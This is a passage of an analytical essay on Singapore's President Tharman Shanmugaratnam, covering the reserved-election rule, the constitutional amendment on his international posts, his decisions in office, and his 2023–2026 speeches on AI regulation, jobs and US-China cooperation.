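Defenders of the rule can answer that Tharman was an exceptional candidate. He had been a prominent and popular minister for two decades, and his rivals were much less well known. The election gives little indication of how a Malay or Indian candidate would do against an equally well-known Chinese one. Defenders can also point out that the rule has no effect while minority candidates keep winning. But in 2017 it contributed to an election in which nobody voted.

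The rule, which covers the Chinese community as well as minorities, is unlikely to reserve another election soon. If every President serves a full term, the next election it could reserve would be in 2047, for Chinese candidates, and the earliest for Malay candidates would be in 2053.

### What the President may say

The President must stay out of political controversy. Wong (2023) said in *Opening Speech by DPM Lawrence Wong for the Second Reading Debate* that the office has no independent domestic role beyond its discretionary powers. Tharman may explain a decision about the reserves, but he may not campaign against a tax or endorse a party.

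A President speaks for the government most clearly in the President's Address, which usually opens a session of Parliament. Tharman delivered one in September 2025, after that year's general election. The Cabinet drafts the Address to set out the government's programme, so it is poor evidence of Tharman's own views. In the debate that followed, the Prime Minister answered for the programme and spoke of the mandate that voters had given "my Government" (Wong, 2025, *PM Lawrence Wong at the Debate on the President's Address 2025*).

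His lectures and interviews are better evidence, although he chooses his subjects within the same limits. He speaks most freely about the world economy and international cooperation. *Tharman, IMF chief warn of structural risks from global public debt* (See, 2026) reports one such appearance with Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director.

The ban on political comment restricts criticism more than praise. In March 2024, Tharman praised Singapore's budgets for avoiding the "magical thinking" of countries that spend first and hope for revenue later (Tham, 2024, *S'pore avoids 'magical thinking, prepares in advance for spending in Budget*). A President who accused the government of such thinking in its budget would cause a constitutional argument.

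### The amendment on international posts

Tharman came to the presidency with four international posts from his time as Senior Minister. They were with the Group of Thirty, the water commission, the UN Human Development Report's advisory board and the World Economic Forum's board of trustees. The Cabinet at first intended him to hold them in his official capacity. But Wong told Parliament on 22 November 2023 that a President acting officially can express only Singapore's official position, whereas these bodies want members to contribute independently. The Attorney-General advised that the Constitution did not clearly allow a President to contribute independently.

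The remedy was a new Article 22Q, set out in Parliament of Singapore's *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Amendment No. 3) Bill* (2023). It allows a President to hold a post in a foreign or international organisation in a private capacity if the Cabinet advises that this serves the national interest and the President agrees. The ban on active involvement in business still applies. The President must follow any Cabinet advice not to say or do something in the role, and must give up the post if the Cabinet advises it. The government *Gazette* publishes a notice of each acceptance or departure. A parallel article covers ministers, who need the Prime Minister's permission.

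Wong said the Cabinet would normally advise a President not to comment on domestic politics, make commitments for Singapore or keep any payment. Tharman received no pay for the four posts.

Parliament passed the bill by 75 votes to eight, with all seven Workers' Party members who voted and one Progress Singapore Party member against (Mothership, 2023). Giam (2023) made the main case for the Workers' Party in *Should the President take up external appointments in his private capacity?*, arguing that the President's duties at home deserved undivided attention, especially at a salary of S$1.57 million a year. Wong replied that international work was part of the job and that the Cabinet would consider how much time each post took. Parliament approved a rise in the President's salary in October 2026 (Devaraj, 2026).

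Giam also asked how a President could contribute independently if the Cabinet could tell him what to say. Under the text, the Cabinet can forbid a statement but cannot dictate one, though a member whose government can silence him is still not fully independent. Giam also asked how the Cabinet would know what the President said in closed meetings abroad. That question is harder to answer, and in practice the arrangement depends on trust.

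He also recalled that the European Ombudsman had objected to Mario Draghi being a member of the G30 while running the European Central Bank. The comparison fits Tharman's years as chairman of the MAS better than his presidency, because the President does not supervise banks.

Other members objected that the bill applied retroactively from 14 September, the day Tharman took office. Leong Mun Wai of the Progress Singapore Party asked why this was necessary if the existing arrangement was lawful. Wong called it a precaution that harmed no one, and said Tharman had attended no formal meetings of the four bodies since taking office. The absence of harm answers the usual objection to retroactive laws, that they penalise people who relied on the old ones. It is a weaker answer to Leong's complaint that Parliament was changing the Constitution to suit one man, although the article also applies to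 Tharman's successors.

Tharman then accepted all four posts in a private capacity, as Mothership's *President Tharman accepts positions in 4 international organisations* (2023) reported. The posts on water and the Human Development Report have since ended, but the Istana still lists the other two.

### Decisions in office

Many of Tharman's formal acts have followed constitutional convention or Cabinet advice. He appointed Lawrence Wong as Prime Minister in May 2024, after Lee Hsien Loong stepped down, and reappointed him after the PAP won the 2025 election. In August 2025, on the Cabinet's advice, he commuted a drug trafficker's death sentence to life imprisonment, the first time since 1998 that a President had spared a prisoner on death row.

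He has more discretion over the annual budget, and he approved those of 2024, 2025 and 2026. He approved the last on 18 March 2026, after war in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and warned in a post of "a long storm of global political instability", according to The Online Citizen's *Tharman approves 2026 Budget, warns of ‘long storm’* (2026). He described the reserves as a buffer for major crises. MS News' *‘These are bracing times’* (2026) reported that in the same post he criticised countries for choosing war and forgetting the purpose of the UN Charter.

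The government has announced no draw on past reserves during Tharman's term. His predecessor, Halimah, approved draws for three consecutive years of the pandemic, which in March 2022 she expected to total about S$42.9 billion (Mothership, 2022). The 2026 crisis has so far cost the budget much less. In May, the government did not expect to need the reserves (Ministry of Finance, *Metrics Determining Introduction and Sizing of Support to Businesses and Households*, 2026). A second support package in July brought total support to around S$2 billion (Ministry of Finance, *Press Conference on Second Support Package*, 2026). The government had run a surplus of S$15 billion the year before.

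State guarantees also fall under the President's financial powers, because the government must pay if the borrower cannot. In February 2025 Wong announced a guarantee for the company that runs Changi Airport, to lower the cost of borrowing for a fifth terminal. Mothership's *Govt to inject a further S$5 billion to build T5* (2025) reported that the government would provide the guarantee with the President's concurrence.

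## How AI entered his speeches, 2023–2026

Tharman began speaking about artificial intelligence (AI) two months after becoming President and has returned to it every year since. He first discussed the effect of chatbots on office work, and later the race between companies, and between countries, to build the most powerful systems. He gives his own views, within the limits on what a President may say, but the Cabinet decides Singapore's AI policy.

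### Office work and worst outcomes

In an on-stage interview at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 15 November 2023, Tharman argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, took over thinking tasks from better-educated and better-paid people (*Transcript of Fireside Chat with President Tharman Shanmugaratnam at Singapore Fintech Festival*, 2023). Earlier automation had mostly replaced routine work in factories and logistics. He saw "something equalising" in the change, and wondered whether AI got so much press because journalists belong to the class it threatens. He expected work that depends on teamwork and emotional skill to gain status. Nurses, for example, would have better tools and more information, while an ageing society might need fewer doctors than it otherwise would.

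He said a recent American study, which he did not name, had found that AI could easily replace about 10 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs, and about half of the tasks in a quarter of jobs. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, has similar numbers. It estimated that language models could affect at least 10 per cent of tasks for around 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks for around 19 per cent.

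If that was his source, he rounded one in five up to one in four and, more importantly, described exposure as replacement. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well. By that definition, drafting a contract is exposed if a model halves the time it takes a lawyer, even if the lawyer keeps the job. Tharman added that people might keep their jobs but find them greatly changed, so his conclusion was closer to the paper than his wording was.

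He also forecast that AI would bring no dramatic change within three or four years but would have a profound effect on the workforce in 10 to 15 years. The first of those periods ends between November 2026 and November 2027, but by his own later account, change came sooner for new graduates. In October 2025 he spoke of fewer entry-level jobs in the sectors most exposed to AI, and a year later of a wider fall in graduate hiring. AI may not be the only cause, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The short-term forecast was probably too cautious about new graduates, but it may still hold for the rest of the workforce. Nobody can judge the longer-term forecast before 2033.

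He also predicted that AI would replace many programming and customer-service jobs and that the shortage of programmers would ease, a narrower prediction that has held up better. The job losses worried him more for developing countries, many of which hoped to grow by exporting such services, than for Singapore, which was short of workers.

Two weeks before the festival, 28 governments, including Singapore's, had agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to cooperate on AI safety. Asked how to regulate AI, Tharman said governments should identify the worst thing that could happen in each field and try to prevent it, rather than try to cover everything. He said that in medicine a person should make life-and-death decisions, and that in finance an ordinary saver should still have a human adviser. In security, he warned, AI could lead rival states into a catastrophe that neither wanted. He also worried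 that deepfakes, combined with social media algorithms, would damage democracy. His approach suits medicine and finance, where regulators have long experience of what can go wrong, but it is harder to apply to a new kind of system whose worst failure nobody has yet seen.

### Regulation as "the next best"

Tharman turned this advice into a general position on 29 May 2024, at the opening of Asia Tech x Singapore, a yearly technology conference. In *Regulating AI* (Tharman, 2024), he borrowed Otto von Bismarck's description of politics and called regulation "the art of the next best". He said that only a complete moratorium on AI innovation would remove the risk of bad outcomes, but that it would also delay advances in medicine and many other fields. Leaving AI to "the law of the jungle", however, would let the largest companies set the norms for medical practice, social media and even warfare.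 He therefore argued that governments should accept some harm, help those affected, and concentrate on preventing the worst.

One of the worst outcomes he had in mind was unsafe AI "going rogue" inside weapons or national surveillance systems. Other countries would respond, possibly with catastrophic results. He saw this as a reason for rivals to cooperate, since every major power is safer if the others keep their systems under control. Supporters of arms control made a similar argument in the Cold War, that a country can want its enemy's missiles to be safe from accidents without trusting the enemy. The argument is weaker for deliberate use, because a state that means to use an AI weapon wants it to be powerful.

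He also wanted quick successes that would give the public confidence in AI, such as earlier detection of eye disease, better warnings of drought and help for pupils stuck on mathematics. He was agnostic about whether AI would displace more jobs than it improved, and thought the outcome depended on how much countries invested in retraining.

In the 2024 speech, Tharman presented stopping AI development completely as the only alternative to accepting some harm. A year later, he considered slower development, an option between the two.

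### Three options for the AI race

Tharman's fullest statement on AI is *Governing AI* (Tharman, 2025), his speech at the same conference on 27 May 2025. He said that seven or eight leading companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each believed that the first to succeed would gain a great deal, so they were putting speed ahead of safety. He blamed the companies' incentives, not their intentions. He acknowledged their efforts to make models more reliable, but said the models were also becoming much larger and more complex. He said that rivalry between states skewed the incentives in the same way, and that having the most advanced AI would not by itself give a country better healthcare or food.

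Tharman set out three options, one of which was to leave AI to competition. He called this irresponsible and compared it to passing the tipping points in climate change and waiting to see whether the scientists were right. He argued that governments do not let fossil fuel companies dictate climate strategy and should not let technology leaders set the terms of the future.

Another was to slow down AI innovation in general, which he said was "not as crazy an idea as it might seem". If the world could reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and put it to wide use in twenty years, it could instead take thirty and spend the extra decade on standards and international agreement. He did not think this would be a great setback, because people would still end up far healthier and more productive than they are today.

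The twenty years were an illustration, and leaders of several AI companies were already forecasting AGI within a few years. If they are right, a ten-year delay looks much worse, because it would make the wait several times longer and postpone treatments for people who are already ill. But governments would also have very little time to write rules unless development slowed.

Tharman rejected a slowdown in AI as "not realistic" for two main reasons. Regulating it across the board would require different rules for each sector and region, and countries would struggle to agree on them. Some would also always free-ride, pushing ahead while others held back.

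His first reason is the weaker one, because although hospitals and banks need different rules, a single limit on training the most powerful models could cover the handful of companies he had just described. Free-riding is a serious obstacle, because a limit would need both the United States and China to take part and some way to check that they complied. But both objections are practical, and he had already granted that the delay itself would do little harm. If the leading developers and their governments agreed on a limit they could verify, most of his case against slowing down would disappear.

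He preferred promoting and regulating AI sector by sector, with more effort on what he called "small AI", meaning AI for particular practical problems. Healthcare was his main example. Singapore's guidelines oblige developers of medical AI to get feedback from clinicians and patients, and the European Union had gone further by legislating. He also wanted AI to help cut energy use and monitor environmental damage, though he admitted that data centres used unsustainable amounts of power and water.

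His other main example was productivity, which he thought people measured too narrowly. If AI lets a firm make 100 units with 50 workers instead of 100, the firm's output per worker doubles. But if the other 50 people stay unemployed, the original 100 still produce only 100 units, so society is no more productive. Society gains when the displaced workers produce something else, so he saw moving them into good jobs as the central economic challenge.

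He was also cautious about AI in schools. He said that education should teach people to think long and hard, and that a chatbot that gives students good homework answers removes their reason to do so.

### The limits of sectoral rules

Sectoral rules apply where people use AI. A health regulator can demand tests of a diagnostic tool before hospitals adopt it, whichever company built the underlying model. But someone could use a general model to design a pathogen or break into a computer network outside any regulated sector. Developers also make many of the important safety decisions before a hospital or bank sees the product. The European law that Tharman cited has separate obligations for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. Legislators added these obligations during negotiations, because the earlier draft dealt mainly with particular uses.

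Tharman treated the erosion of trust in democracy and the use of AI in war as separate dangers, and said nobody yet had a solution to the first. He did not say that sectoral rules would be enough. He wanted global governance for the worst risks but expected it to take time. In the meantime he called for "coalitions of the willing", in which governments, scientists, companies and civil society would agree on rules without waiting for a universal treaty.

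These coalitions would set norms, decide how much companies must disclose, and agree on common benchmarks for comparing the safety of different companies' systems. Benchmarks make it possible to test a general model before anyone uses it, which would fill part of the gap that sectoral rules leave.

A coalition cannot force a company outside it to comply, although members with large markets could refuse to buy systems that fail its tests. The free-rider problem that Tharman raised against a slowdown therefore also applies to his own proposal. It is probably less severe, because passing a safety test should be a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than giving up years of progress.

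His example of what such a coalition could do was the Singapore Conference on AI, where scientists had agreed a month earlier on priorities for safety research. Their document, the Singapore Consensus, divides the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Research priorities are easier for scientists to agree on than bans are for governments, because they don't require any company or country to give anything up. Who attended may have mattered as much as the document. In January 2026, Tharman said in *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder* that the conference had brought in many of the best scientists from both the United States and China, which was no longer easy to do, and that neither government had pushed back.

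### AI and the world order

Tharman discussed AI as part of a larger argument about economic order in the Per Jacobsson Lecture, which he gave at the IMF in Washington on 15 October 2025. In *An Era of Possibility* (Tharman, 2025), he said that the open, rules-based order was at its weakest in 80 years, partly because many governments had neglected people who lost out from trade and technology. He said that rebuilding cooperation would require better jobs, a steadier relationship between the United States and China, and reform of the main international bodies alongside new coalitions.

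Tharman said AI was reducing entry-level jobs in some sectors. He also said the United States and China might separate completely in AI and other technologies, each with its own "AI stack" of chips, models and software, which he thought would make the world more dangerous. He described AI safety as a problem no country could solve alone and named four of the greatest dangers: scams and cyberattacks that are hard to stop, misinformation that undermines democracy, AI-designed bioweapons, and autonomous warfare without agreed rules. Most of these fall outside the sectors he had discussed in May.

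He proposed starting with an independent scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The UN General Assembly had voted in August to create one for AI. The AI panel's job is harder than the IPCC's in at least one way, because the IPCC takes years to produce its main reports and AI can change greatly within months. The companies that build the newest models also hold much of the evidence about them.

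Tharman added that the United States and China "must be at the table", since they host the leading developers. A coalition of the willing may not meet this condition, because either country could decline to join.

In January 2026, Tharman discussed AI competition between the United States and China in an interview at Davos with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. He said there were "several AI races" rather than one: in basic research, in applying AI to fields such as healthcare and robotics, and in persuading other countries to adopt one's standards. He argued that neither country was likely to win them all, so they could compete hard in some areas and still cooperate in others, for example by spreading AI tools for drug discovery cheaply around the world.

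The argument holds only if winning the research race does not also mean winning the others. Eight months earlier, he had said the companies were rushing because they believed that whoever built AGI first would gain a great deal. If they are right, a country that expects to win has much less reason to hold back or share.

He accepted that the Cold War was a poor model for an agreement, because private companies develop AI, it advances faster than governments can follow, and inspectors cannot count algorithms as they can warheads. He thought the United States and China could still agree to rule out the worst dangers, including AI control of nuclear weapons, runaway misinformation and cyberattacks by non-state groups. They had already made a start on the first in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

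A less encouraging sign came in September 2026, when Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, reported in *特朗普：与习近平会晤期间不会就设置AI防护栏采取行动* that President Trump expected no action on AI guardrails at his summit with Xi. Tharman had allowed for slow progress among the major powers, saying at Davos that vulnerable countries are sometimes the first to want guardrails and that the major powers come on board later. He also thought Europe had some leverage as a large market for AI.

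### First jobs and small AI

By the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok on 12 October 2026, the effect of AI on work had become his most pressing theme. He appeared there with Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF and World Bank president Ajay Banga, whose advisory council on jobs he co-chairs. *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* (Tham, 2026) quoted him as saying, "This is not a one-off shock. This is a whole new era."

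His main evidence was a fall in the hiring of new graduates. He said it was clearest in technology companies but was spreading in the United States and elsewhere. AsiaOne's *'Don't fixate on one model'* (2026) reported his claim that American demand for graduates had fallen for the first time in a century and that their pay advantage over non-graduates had shrunk significantly. A smaller pay advantage does not prove that demand has fallen, since the advantage also shrank in the 1970s, when the supply of graduates was growing quickly.

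He wanted governments to adopt a permanent policy of encouraging companies to hire new graduates. He argued that a cohort that waits a year for work loses skills and trust in the future, and then has to compete with the next cohort. He compared the idea with the support governments gave young people's first jobs during the global financial crisis and the pandemic.

He spoke of "incentivising" employers, which could mean a wage subsidy, a tax break or help with training costs. A wage subsidy would share the weakness of his 2009 Jobs Credit, and a permanent one would waste money every year. Firms might also hire subsidised graduates in place of other workers. But a first job teaches skills that benefit later employers, so companies may offer too few first jobs without incentives, even outside recessions.

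He also wanted universities to include more internships and longer periods of work in their courses. Since nobody knows which skills will last, he told education planners not to commit to one model. Some fields would need deep expertise and others a broad education.

The panel's title was "Small AI: More and Better Jobs". By then "small AI" had a more specific meaning, which Tham described as affordable applications built for local languages, infrastructure and budgets. Banga gave the example of a platform in India that would let a farmer who cannot read point a phone at a diseased plant and order the right insecticide. He expected such tools to create local jobs in farming, construction, primary healthcare, tourism and manufacturing, so that poorer countries would rely less on outsourced work from rich ones. This partly answers the worry Tharman raised in 2023 about exports of programming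 and customer services. It is still mostly a hope, because a tool that makes a farmer more productive may raise the farmer's income without creating a job for anyone else.

Tharman was more interested in the "one-person company", in which someone uses AI to do work that once needed several employees. He pointed to the Chinese province of Zhejiang, where an alliance gives such companies shared access to computing power, AI models and professional services. He regarded them as a new source of jobs and wanted governments to encourage them. People who run these companies have more independence than employees, but usually less security.

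His call for hiring incentives was advice to governments in general, not an announcement of Singaporean policy. Prime Minister Wong set out the government's approach in a separate speech the same day. Devaraj (2026) reported in *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* that Singapore would adopt AI at a pace that lets most people benefit, and that Wong wanted employers to keep mentoring junior staff. Tharman shares the concern about junior staff, but his proposal in Bangkok for permanent state support was his own.

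On 5 November 2026 Tharman launched an English edition of *Lianhe Zaobao*, which relies on AI translation. He then talked with its editor about AI, multiculturalism and the role of the media, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *《联合早报》正式推出英文版网站 致力向各族群读者传递早报视野* (2026). The edition is a modest example of small AI because it lets Singaporeans who cannot read Chinese follow the paper's reporting. Copy editors still check selected translations for clarity and cultural context before publication, according to Chin's *SPH Media launches multilingual editions of key news titles* (2026).
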